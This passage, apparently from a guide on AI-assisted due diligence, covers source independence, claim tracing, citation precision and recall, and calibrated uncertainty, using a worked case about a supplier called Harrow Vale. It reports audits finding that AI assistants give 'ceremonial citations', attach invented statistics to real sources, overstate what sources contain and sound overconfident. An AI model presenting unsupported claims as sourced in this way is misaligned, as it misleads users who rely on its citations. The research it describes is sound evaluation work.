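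Some sources fall between independent and copied. Two journalists might interview the same former colleague of Reid, and each might learn something the other missed. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight such reports deserve when each is right 65% of the time. Under their weights, three agreeing reports raise confidence from 50% to 86% if they are independent, 74% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 65% if they are copies.

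Telling a model to count each source once gives the right result when reports are pure copies, but it discards evidence when they are at least partly independent. When Shao and colleagues told models how much the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them almost perfectly without this instruction. When given the instruction, both models followed it, and their answers for independent reports moved about 20 percentage points away from the correct probability. The instruction did help Claude Haiku 5.5 with copied reports, which it tended to overcount. Web pages don't show how much they depend on one another, so the strongest models will probably find it harder to identify copies than to weigh them.

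### How repetition sways models

News articles are often copied. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample left out most of the archive, including many of the matching articles. In a smaller set of pairs sorted by cause, most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

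Metales and colleagues also gave four older models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the figure rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the same note. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report, but with the note it rejected every claim, including the true ones. A copied claim still has one source, and the model should have counted it once.

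Copies still sway models when they are reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models web pages that contradicted their initial answers to contested questions. Paraphrases of a single page changed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for separate pages. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found that copies can also crowd primary evidence out of the search results before a model weighs any evidence.

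### How shared errors reveal copying

Data sites do not always credit their sources, so an assistant may have to infer which sites copied from others. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) introduced a method for this, copy-aware truth discovery, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, listed United Airlines' false "second bankruptcy" of 2008 among recent rumours.

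The method relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two good sources will often agree on the right answer without any contact, but they will seldom make the same mistake. In one test, Dong and colleagues assumed that a source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is then:

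- if they are independent: 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0004
- if one copies the other: (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.16

One shared mistake is therefore 400 times more likely if there was copying, whereas a shared right answer is only 1.2 times more likely and so is almost no evidence of copying.

The factor of 400 assumes that all mistakes are equally common. Dong and colleagues point out that out-of-date values can be more common than other errors, which makes them weaker evidence of copying. Two data sites that still list a former director may have read the register separately. If both misspell her street in the same way, they very probably have a common source.

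The paper's main example has five databases that list the employers of five researchers. One database is right about everyone. Another has three mistakes, and two more have copied it, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. The shared mistakes reveal which databases are copies. Once the copies are excluded, only one researcher's employer remains undecided, and giving extra weight to the most accurate database settles it.

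The method still gives copiers some weight, because they may check some entries or add their own. A site that copies 80% of its entries from one source gets a fifth of a vote.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting was right for 71% of the books, and the best version of the method was right for 89%. A vote among the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58%, so how often a shop was copied was a poor guide to its accuracy.

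An assistant with five pages about one company has too little data for these statistics, but it can still look for unusual errors that the pages share. It should not expect this to catch a careful fraudster. In one simulation, six dishonest sources that copied only half of their entries were enough to get a false value accepted.

### LaunderBench

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that several pages share one weak origin. It contains 100 scenarios, each with five web pages about an invented subject, such as the founding date of a town called Veramoor. The pages agree, but their citations all lead back to a single poor source, such as an anonymous forum guess or an unsourced wiki edit. The model sees all five pages and which page cites which. It fails if it presents the claim as established.

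A model could pass by doubting every claim, so 96 of the scenarios have a matched control. Each control makes the same claim but backs it with at least two primary records that do not cite each other, so the model should accept it.

Seven of the 12 models presented weakly sourced claims as established 29% to 96% of the time. The other five did so 0% to 5% of the time. They also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they were not simply doubting every claim. GPT-4o-mini accepted almost every claim. Among the six models that failed most often, 79% of the wrong answers cited agreement between several sources.

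In these scenarios, the origin's text often shows that it is weak evidence, for instance by calling the figure a guess. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote another 100 pairs of scenarios in uniformly neutral language. The scenarios in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages had one origin or two. The table shows how often seven of the models presented the claim as established.

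| Model | Weak origin | Matched control | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

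Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the citations. Sonnet and Haiku had apparently relied on the origin's wording. The neutral version is closer to due diligence, because a data site's page is worded as confidently as the register it draws on. Newer models have replaced most of these and may do better.

### Recognising a shared origin and using it

Some models can identify that sources share an origin but still fail to account for it in their answers. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified the weak origin in 97 of 100 scenarios. They then had it summarise the pages and answer from the summary alone, and it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. That number fell to three when they added the model's own assessment of the sources to the summary.

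Giving GPT-4o-mini a conclusion about the sources helped more than giving it more detail about them. It failed in 22 of 30 scenarios when given a full map of which page cited which, and in none when given the conclusion.

Jiao and colleagues also had Claude Opus read the pages and pass a summary and an explicit verdict to four OpenAI models that had often failed. They presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 controls. The verdict worked equally well as a fixed sentence or a structured data field. When Opus instead explained the sourcing in its own words, the models still accepted no weak claims but accepted only 344 of the controls, partly because the summaries contained unnecessary caveats.

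The four models followed the explicit verdict even when it was wrong, so their answers were only as reliable as the tracing behind it. A weaker model mistook the weak origin for independent sources in 41 scenarios, and the four models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 resulting answers.

The verdicts also had no option for a reliable source that other pages copy, as with Harrow Vale's register entry. Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the format.

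Invented subjects stop models from answering from memory, but they make the failure rates hard to apply to real searches. The rates also depend on which model wrote the scenarios. Five commercial models that failed often had an average failure rate of 67% on the main set, written by Claude Opus, but 31% and 39% on smaller sets written by o3 and Gemini, respectively. They still failed more often than the five careful models on those smaller sets. Some of the caution was also a product of the test materials, since Sonnet rejected 13 controls partly because their web addresses were obvious placeholders.

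A small test on 20 real cases of circular reporting showed a similar contrast. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 as established, while Opus presented one. But Opus sometimes recalled that a claim was false, which couldn't have happened with invented subjects. A bigger limitation for due diligence is that every LaunderBench page shows its citations, while a real data site may show none.

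### Tracing a claim to its origin

To trace a claim, the assistant should open the source that a page cites, then the source cited there, and continue until it reaches the primary record, the document that first establishes the fact. For Harrow Vale's net assets, the primary record is the accounts the company filed.

When citations don't show where a report came from, the assistant can compare wording. Metales and colleagues' program, which looks for shared runs of five words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. Rewrites usually keep the names and figures, so a second check flagged a report as a copy if less than 40% of its names, figures and quotations were new. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. In ordinary journalism, however, it caught only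 17% of reports that shared a source, because reporters add details of their own.

Matching figures show little about whether company records are independent or copied, because every correct page will give the same net assets. Bara proves more generally that identical reports can come from one origin or from several, and that their content cannot always show which. The assistant should look for shared details that a separate reading of the evidence would be unlikely to reproduce, such as a typing error or an odd rounding. If the publication dates are reliable, they can then suggest who copied whom.

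After grouping the pages by origin, the assistant should keep one page from each group before weighing the evidence. Metales and colleagues found that, in a simulated news stream, this reduced the share of copied false claims accepted by four models. The reduction was 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims the models accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The assistant should still keep any information a copier has added. If one of the data sites publishes its own record of how promptly Harrow Vale pays suppliers, that record is new evidence, even though the site's copied list of directors is not.

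For the worked case, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Pages found | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| Reid is a director | Register and three data sites | One: Harrow Vale's own filing |
| Reid left on 30 October | Trade article | One, as yet unidentified |
| Net assets were £1.2 million in March 2025 | Register and three data sites | One: the filed accounts |
| A creditor has petitioned to wind up the company | Gazette notice | One: the petition |

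The assistant should search again for the article's source. If the journalist relied on a company announcement, both accounts of Reid's position come from Harrow Vale, and the later one is probably more reliable. If the journalist spoke to Reid, the article is independent of the company. If the assistant can't find out, it should say so, cite the register rather than the data sites, and report one source on each side instead of four against one.

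## Showing where each statement comes from

Tracing a claim to its origin helps users only if they can see the sources. Attribution means linking each statement in an answer to a source that supports that specific statement, not just a page on the same subject. The statement also has to follow from what the assistant read, with nothing added from memory or guesswork.

Harrow Vale's accounts support the statement "Harrow Vale had net assets of £1.2 million on 31 March 2025", but not "Harrow Vale is solvent", even though the citation would link to a genuine document. A correctly attributed statement can also be false. "Anna Reid is a director" matches the register, but is wrong if she left the board in October.

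### Precision and recall

Researchers mostly score attribution with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that have it. Suppose an assistant tells Harrow Vale's customer five things:

| Statement | Citation | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists the company as "active" | Register | Yes |
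| Net assets were £1.2 million on 31 March 2025 | Accounts | Yes |
| A creditor has petitioned to wind the company up | Gazette notice | Yes |
| The company can pay its debts | Accounts | No |
| Reid left on 30 October | None | No citation |

Three of the four citations are good, and three of the five statements have support:

precision = 3/4 = 75%

recall = 3/5 = 60%

The uncited statement counts against recall even if it is true. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the same rule when grading research tools. Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%, so a developer who tracks only precision could reward an assistant for citing less. Neither measure penalizes omissions, so an answer with only the first two statements would score 100% on both without mentioning the petition.

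The idea behind both measures predates today's assistants. In 2021 Google researchers proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which human judges decide whether a statement is true "according to" its source. In 2023 a benchmark called ALCE used a language model to make that judgement, and scored answers on citation recall and precision. Automatic judging made large audits practical, but one model's mistakes can affect another model's score.

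### The EBU and BBC study

In the best-known audit, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists judged the assistants' answers. The EBU is an association of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 3,113 questions about the news, in 14 languages. The main results are based only on 2,709 answers to 30 questions that every broadcaster used.

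The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of those answers. The most common was sourcing, with significant problems in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would have been about 18%.

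Some answers credited a broadcaster by name but linked to another source or to nothing. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The judges worked for the organisations whose work the assistants were using, so they had a stake in the outcome, but many of the errors are easy to verify. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claim. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he had not. An assistant would make the same mistake if it found no penalty on a regulator's website and wrote that the regulator had cleared the firm.

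The BBC had run a similar test earlier. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis but does not appear to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

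Coverage of the study shows why an assistant should cite the primary record. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* gives 42% as the share of UK adults who completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The EBU and BBC report puts that share at just over a third. Its 42% refers to adults who would trust a news source less if an AI summary contained errors. An assistant that repeated the article's figure and linked to the article would give a wrong answer but still score perfectly on precision and recall.

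### Audits of search and research tools

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews seem to disagree about how often the cited pages support the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 11% lacked sufficient support, according to a survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). The Decoder reports that Oumi, an AI company, audited 4,326 searches and found that the linked pages did not fully back 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% after it moved to Gemini 3.

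Much of the gap could come from what each audit counted. The first audit scored single claims, while Oumi scored whole answers, and an overview in the first audit contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim would be:

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 78%

Unsupported claims probably cluster in the same overviews, which would make the real share of affected overviews lower. But even a low error rate per claim can leave most answers with at least one unsupported claim, and a buyer who relies on the whole answer needs to know about it.

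Oumi's figures need some caution because Oumi used AI to grade the answers. Google also called the testing flawed and unlike real searches, TechSpot reports. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% over the same period. Perhaps the newer model answered more often from its training and then added links that only partly supported its answers.

Deep-research tools, which run many searches and write a long cited report, vary even more. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. The share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 31% to 79%. GPT-5 had both the highest score, in deep-research mode, and the lowest, in ordinary web search, so the same model can cite well or badly depending on the product around it. An AI judge assessed the citations, and its verdicts matched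 human ones only moderately (a correlation of 0.62), so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single score.

*DeepTRACE* also measures "thoroughness", the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. Thoroughness is a poor target for due diligence because an assistant could raise its score by citing all three data sites alongside the register.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where citations go wrong in three leading open-source research tools. Each tool uses one AI agent to search, another to write notes and a third to assemble the report. Citation recall was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The tool with the lowest score was built on a much smaller model and often attached invented statistics to real sources.

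In the best of the three tools, extracts copied from a single page were faulty 3.8% of the time. Notes that combined several pages had a mistake in 70.8% of the sentences tested, counting lost citations as well as invented facts. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the final agent the extracts instead of the notes, recall on a larger set of questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the agent not to use uncited information raised recall about as much. The gains in recall are little larger than the margin of error, but an assistant should still keep the source's own words beside each claim until it has written the answer, because doing so takes little effort.

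Sometimes a claim has support that the reader can't find. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, a 2026 audit of chatbot searches, found that a substantial share of claims were supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or by a search result the assistant never cited, which is no better for the reader than having no source.

Some links that AI assistants cite do not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten older models and research tools. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. When three newer models could use a link-checking program, dead links fell below 1% of their citations,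 though the program could not classify another 10% to 20%. A working link shows only that the page exists, and the program may misjudge links to company records because the archive may never have saved a small company's page.

Recent models still overstate what their sources contain. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received research papers and reported how closely each matched a question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims. Checking claims before answering is therefore worthwhile, provided the assistant rereads the source before deleting any.

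### What readers do with citations

Readers rarely catch these errors. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and gave them answers with no citations, one or five. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Surveys suggest that people check more often, but respondents may well overstate this. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

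In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised participants' trust in answers even when they were random links taken from other people's questions, though less than relevant links did. When participants checked the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, so an assistant should lose no trust by citing one primary record instead of several copies.

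*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 Americans read AI search answers on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccines. Adding links raised trust overall, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was clear for only three of the nine topics, and none of them resembled a check on a supplier, where someone with £40,000 at stake might check the links more carefully.

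Even so, an assistant shouldn't rely on the user to open a source and find a problem. If a figure is 20 months old, the assistant should state its date in the same sentence. The Munich court similarly held that links do not excuse a false summary.

### What a record citation needs

A link to a register often isn't enough to identify the evidence, because the page changes whenever someone files a document. A buyer who opens Harrow Vale's entry in January may find new accounts there but not the figure the assistant quoted. A due-diligence citation should therefore record the six items in the table, which assumes that Harrow Vale filed unaudited accounts on 18 December 2025.

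| What to record | Accounts | Petition notice |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | Companies House, publishing the company's document | The gazette, publishing a creditor's notice |
| Record identifier | Company number and the particular filing | Notice number and court case number |
| Event date | 31 March 2025 | The day the creditor presented the petition |
| Filing or publication date | 18 December 2025 | 2 December 2026 |
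| Retrieval date | 6 December 2026 | 6 December 2026 |
| Checked or self-declared | Self-declared, with no audit | A creditor's claim, on which the court has not ruled |

The last row is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful to the buyer. The assistant should name both the publisher and whoever supplied the information, because "According to Companies House" would make the company's own figure of £1.2 million sound like an official finding.

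If a field is missing, the assistant should leave it blank in its notes rather than fill in the nearest available date. The trade article, for instance, has no record identifier, and its last field would have to stay blank until the assistant finds the journalist's source.

### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence services have long judged the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information, while a word like "official" blurs the two. The system often called the Admiralty code uses a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) for the source and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) for the information. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. A doubtful rumour from a usually reliable source might get B4, while information from a source with no track record would get F1 if other sources had confirmed it.

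For Harrow Vale, the main benefit would be making the assistant identify the source. Companies House might deserve a B as the source of Reid's entry, but if the source is Harrow Vale, which supplied the entry, the assistant should choose F because it knows nothing about Harrow Vale's record. The three data sites wouldn't improve the number, because copies can't confirm a report.

In a chat answer, the code's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Most buyers have never seen it, and the key would be longer than the answer. The grades also look more exact than they are, since two careful people could easily disagree about whether a trade magazine is "usually" or "fairly" reliable. An assistant seldom knows enough about a source's track record to decide, so if it graded honestly, it would give many sources an F. It can use the grades in its notes and give the user the reasons in plain words,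 such as "the company's own figure" or "I found only one report of this".

### One sentence, rewritten twice

The poor answer in the worked case said that Harrow Vale had "net assets of £1.2 million", with no date or source. With full provenance, and with zeros standing in for the company number, the statement becomes:

> Harrow Vale Components Ltd (company number 00000000) had net assets of £1.2 million on 31 March 2025, according to unaudited accounts that the company filed at Companies House on 18 December 2025 and that I read on 6 December 2026.

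That suits a written report that somebody may need to defend later. In conversation, a few such sentences in a row would bury the petition. A shorter version could be:

> Harrow Vale's latest accounts, which are unaudited, showed net assets of £1.2 million in March 2025.

The short form keeps the date and the lack of an audit because either could change the buyer's mind. The company number and the retrieval date apply to the whole answer, so the assistant can give them once at the end. It can leave the filing date out of the text and let readers find it through the link, which should open the accounts themselves rather than the company's front page on the register.

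## Saying how sure the answer is, or that the records do not settle it

Most buyers never open a citation, so they rely on an answer's wording to judge how far to trust it. An assistant therefore has to word a near-certain statement differently from a probable one. When the available evidence does not settle the question, it has to say so.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% sure of each of ten statements, about eight should be true. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, because one false statement doesn't show that an assistant is poorly calibrated.

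Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *NOVA* (2026) applies this measure to models that answer from retrieved passages.

The Brier score measures the error on each statement separately, as (p − y)², and averages the results. Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and an assistant that always says 50% gets 0.25.

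Suppose three assistants judge the same ten statements about suppliers, seven of which are true:

| Assistant | Confidence that each statement is true | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 95% for six (all true), 30% for four (one true) | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Assistant A's Brier score is:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25

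That is no better than saying 50% every time. B is perfectly calibrated but gives a buyer no idea which three statements are false. C is slightly less well calibrated but much more useful, and the Brier score reflects this.

### How well models know when they are right

Models tend to be much less accurate than their stated confidence implies, even when they can search. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web-browsing agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark that demands persistent searching. When the agents reported 90% to 94% confidence, even the most accurate one was right only 53% of the time. Their confidence still helped to rank the answers. Accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average when it was above 95%.

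*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with three ways of asking agents for their confidence. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. If so, an assistant would do better to judge its evidence before drafting the answer.

It is less clear whether searching itself makes calibration worse. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 questions about fixed facts, with and without search. The paper's latest version reports tests from August 2026. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91%, but it also raised the model's calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17 and its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.29. Kale concludes that search made the models overconfident.

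Overconfidence alone cannot explain an error of 0.17. A model that is right 91% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 9 points on average, and even claiming complete certainty every time would give a Brier score of only 0.09. Either GPT-5 was far too doubtful about many correct answers, or the calculation contains a mistake.

Kale also found that, on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76% of the time when it searched once and 27% when it searched twice. For GPT-5, the figures were 81% and 69%. This is probably because harder questions needed more searching, not because the second search caused errors. An assistant that struggled to find an answer therefore has reason to be less sure of it.

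Developers can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. On one set of factual questions answered without search, this cut calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. A developer could do the same for company checks, but would first need many answers already known to be true or false. The correction also can't separate true answers from false ones when the model is equally confident in both, which is assistant B's problem.

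Most assistants express doubt in words, which are also unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies of the problem. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than hedge. Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that models use hedging words inconsistently, so "likely" may mean different things in two answers. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, and both apply to a buyer worried about losing £40,000.

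### Three reasons for doubt

"I'm 70% sure" doesn't tell a buyer what to do next, because that depends on why the assistant is unsure.

| Reason for doubt | In the worked case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The record may be outdated | The accounts describe March 2025 | Newer figures from the company |
| The sources conflict | The register lists Anna Reid, and an article says she left | Her resignation letter |
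| The assistant may have misread a record | It may have taken £1.2 million from a poorly scanned balance sheet | Opening the accounts again |

The assistant can often resolve the last kind of doubt by rereading the record, and should mention it to the user only if the document remains unclear.

Kale's annotators sorted a sample of wrong answers by cause. Models mishandling good evidence accounted for at most about 17% of the failures in any group. Poor queries and poor or outdated sources caused most of the rest. Mishandling evidence may matter more in due diligence, since Hu and colleagues found that conflicting pages often misled models that already had the right page.

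OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests phrases such as "If my information is up to date". Such phrases indicate why an answer is uncertain, but "The latest accounts are from March 2025" is more useful to a buyer.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

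p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

p(1 + L) > L, so p > L/(1 + L)

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (L = 1), the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward (L = 9), the threshold is 90%. Developers can also use this kind of scoring to teach models to abstain.

The stakes determine L. Suppose Harrow Vale's customer would make £4,000 from the deal but lose the £40,000 deposit if the company collapsed. Then L is 10, and the assistant should be more than 91% sure before it tells the customer that paying is safe. If someone is just curious about the company's age, L may be below 1, and the assistant can give a reasonable guess.

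The rule fails if p is wrong. An assistant with the record of *BrowseConf*'s best agent might state 92% confidence and pass a 90% threshold. At its real accuracy of 53%, its answers would score:

0.53 − (0.47 × 9) = −3.7

That is much worse than abstaining every time.

Abstaining can also be expensive, because a user who needed a warning doesn't get one. Suppose silence costs M points whenever the warning would have been true. The assistant should then give the warning when:

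p > L/(1 + L + M)

With L = 9 and M = 20, the threshold falls from 90% to 30%. So the right threshold can be very different for a missed warning and a false accusation. If the assistant wrongly links Anna Reid to a sanctions list, the harm falls mainly on Reid, who isn't in the conversation and can't correct the error. If the assistant leaves out a real winding-up petition, the buyer may lose £40,000.

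An assistant can often avoid this trade-off by making a narrower statement, such as reporting the petition without claiming that Harrow Vale can't pay its debts. But even a narrow, true statement like "Someone called Anna Reid is on a sanctions list" can damage the Anna Reid being checked if the listed person is a stranger with the same name. The credit report in the *Ramirez* case created a similar problem by flagging a possible match. The assistant should therefore compare birth dates before mentioning the list.

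There is also a choice between a confident answer and silence. OpenAI's 2025 document ranks five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't give them scores. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 0.6 and a hedged wrong one costs 1.5, while a confident mistake still costs 9. A hedged answer then beats abstaining when:

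0.6p − 1.5(1 − p) > 0, so p > 71%

A confident answer beats a hedged one when:

p − 9(1 − p) > 0.6p − 1.5(1 − p), so p > 95%

Between 71% and 95% confidence, the assistant should answer and hedge. The limits depend on the invented scores, but such a range exists whenever hedging reduces the penalty for a mistake by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a right answer.

### Reporting a search that found nothing

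"I found no court judgments against Harrow Vale" could mean that the assistant searched the official register of judgments, or only that it typed the company's name into a search engine. Suppose 10% of similar suppliers have an unpaid judgment. If the search would find 90% of such judgments, finding nothing reduces the chance that Harrow Vale has one to:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the search would find only 5% of them, the chance falls only from 10% to 9.5%. An assistant using free web search is probably closer to this case, because the official register charges for searches.

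An assistant that finds nothing should therefore name the registers it searched, the company number it used and the date. It should also say which relevant records it didn't search. For example:

> On 6 December 2026 I found no winding-up order against company number 00000000 in the company register or the gazette. A very recent order might not appear yet. I didn't search the register of court judgments, which charges a fee.

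*A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a system that a Greek venture-capital fund uses to research companies. The system is designed to show gaps in its reports. An analyst picks a company, and several AI agents look into its market, competitors and recent news. For finances, the system downloads the company's official filings from the Greek business registry and extracts figures such as revenue and liabilities, citing the document and page.

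If a company has no Greek registry number, usually because it is foreign, an agent searches commercial databases such as Crunchbase and Dealroom. If those don't have the figure either, the agent writes "Not Found" in its place, in the same format as a real entry. The analyst can then distinguish official figures, commercial estimates and gaps. Alexandrou and Pramatari reason that a missing figure does less harm to an investment decision than a plausible one that nobody can verify.

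This is a sensible design, but the paper reports no test of how accurate the system is or how often it still makes up a figure. A user who sees "Not Found" also can't tell why the figure is missing. A UK supplier's profit might be missing because small companies can lawfully leave it out of their filed accounts, because the accounts are overdue, or because the software failed to read the document. Of these, only overdue accounts would be a warning sign, so an assistant should give the reason when it knows it.

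### How readers react to doubt

*U-Lens* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which expressions of uncertainty affected people's trust in an answer, their agreement with it and the decisions they made. The difficulty is getting readers to respond to these expressions in a useful way.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty cues on individual words, on the relations between parts of an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not appear to help them notice its errors. Perhaps the markings made the unmarked text look safe. Cues on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

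The most worrying result for due diligence came from cues on relations, which led people to click fewer links, run fewer web searches and say they relied on the AI more. They seem to have treated the AI's description of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking. An assistant might counter this by naming the check that would settle the matter, such as asking Harrow Vale for recent bank statements, but this has not been tested.

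### The case against caveats

Developers have reasons to cut caveats. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats because they interrupted the conversation. OpenAI said the changes reflected user feedback. A hedge also makes a right answer less useful. Cattan and colleagues found that models often hedge even when their sources agree. Readers can then miss a serious warning among the needless ones.

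These are good arguments against vague or routine caveats, but much weaker ones against a caveat that could change the user's decision, which is roughly the test in OpenAI's 2025 document. "Company records can contain errors" fails that test because it applies to every company and gives the user nothing to act on. "The court has not yet ruled on the petition" passes because the buyer can wait for the hearing.

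The document gives an example close to due diligence, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer gives the reported reasons, marks any others as possibilities, and says that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating one motive as fact is a violation, and so is replying that it's hard to say and all speculation.

A developer that relies on quick user ratings will also hear more about annoying caveats than about missing ones. People can judge immediately whether an answer is pleasant to read, but a buyer may not learn for weeks that a missing caveat cost them a deposit.

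### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current Model Spec, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One of the values is honesty and transparency. This includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

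The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more practical detail. Under it, models should warn more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences, use plain words instead of percentages unless the user or developer wants numbers, and round figures they are unsure of. The new version drops much of the old guidance on style, so it may not keep all of these instructions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

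An earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's release notes. Due diligence often needs such a rule. If a buyer writes "Since Harrow Vale is solvent, draft an email confirming the payment", the assistant should question whether Harrow Vale is solvent before writing the email.

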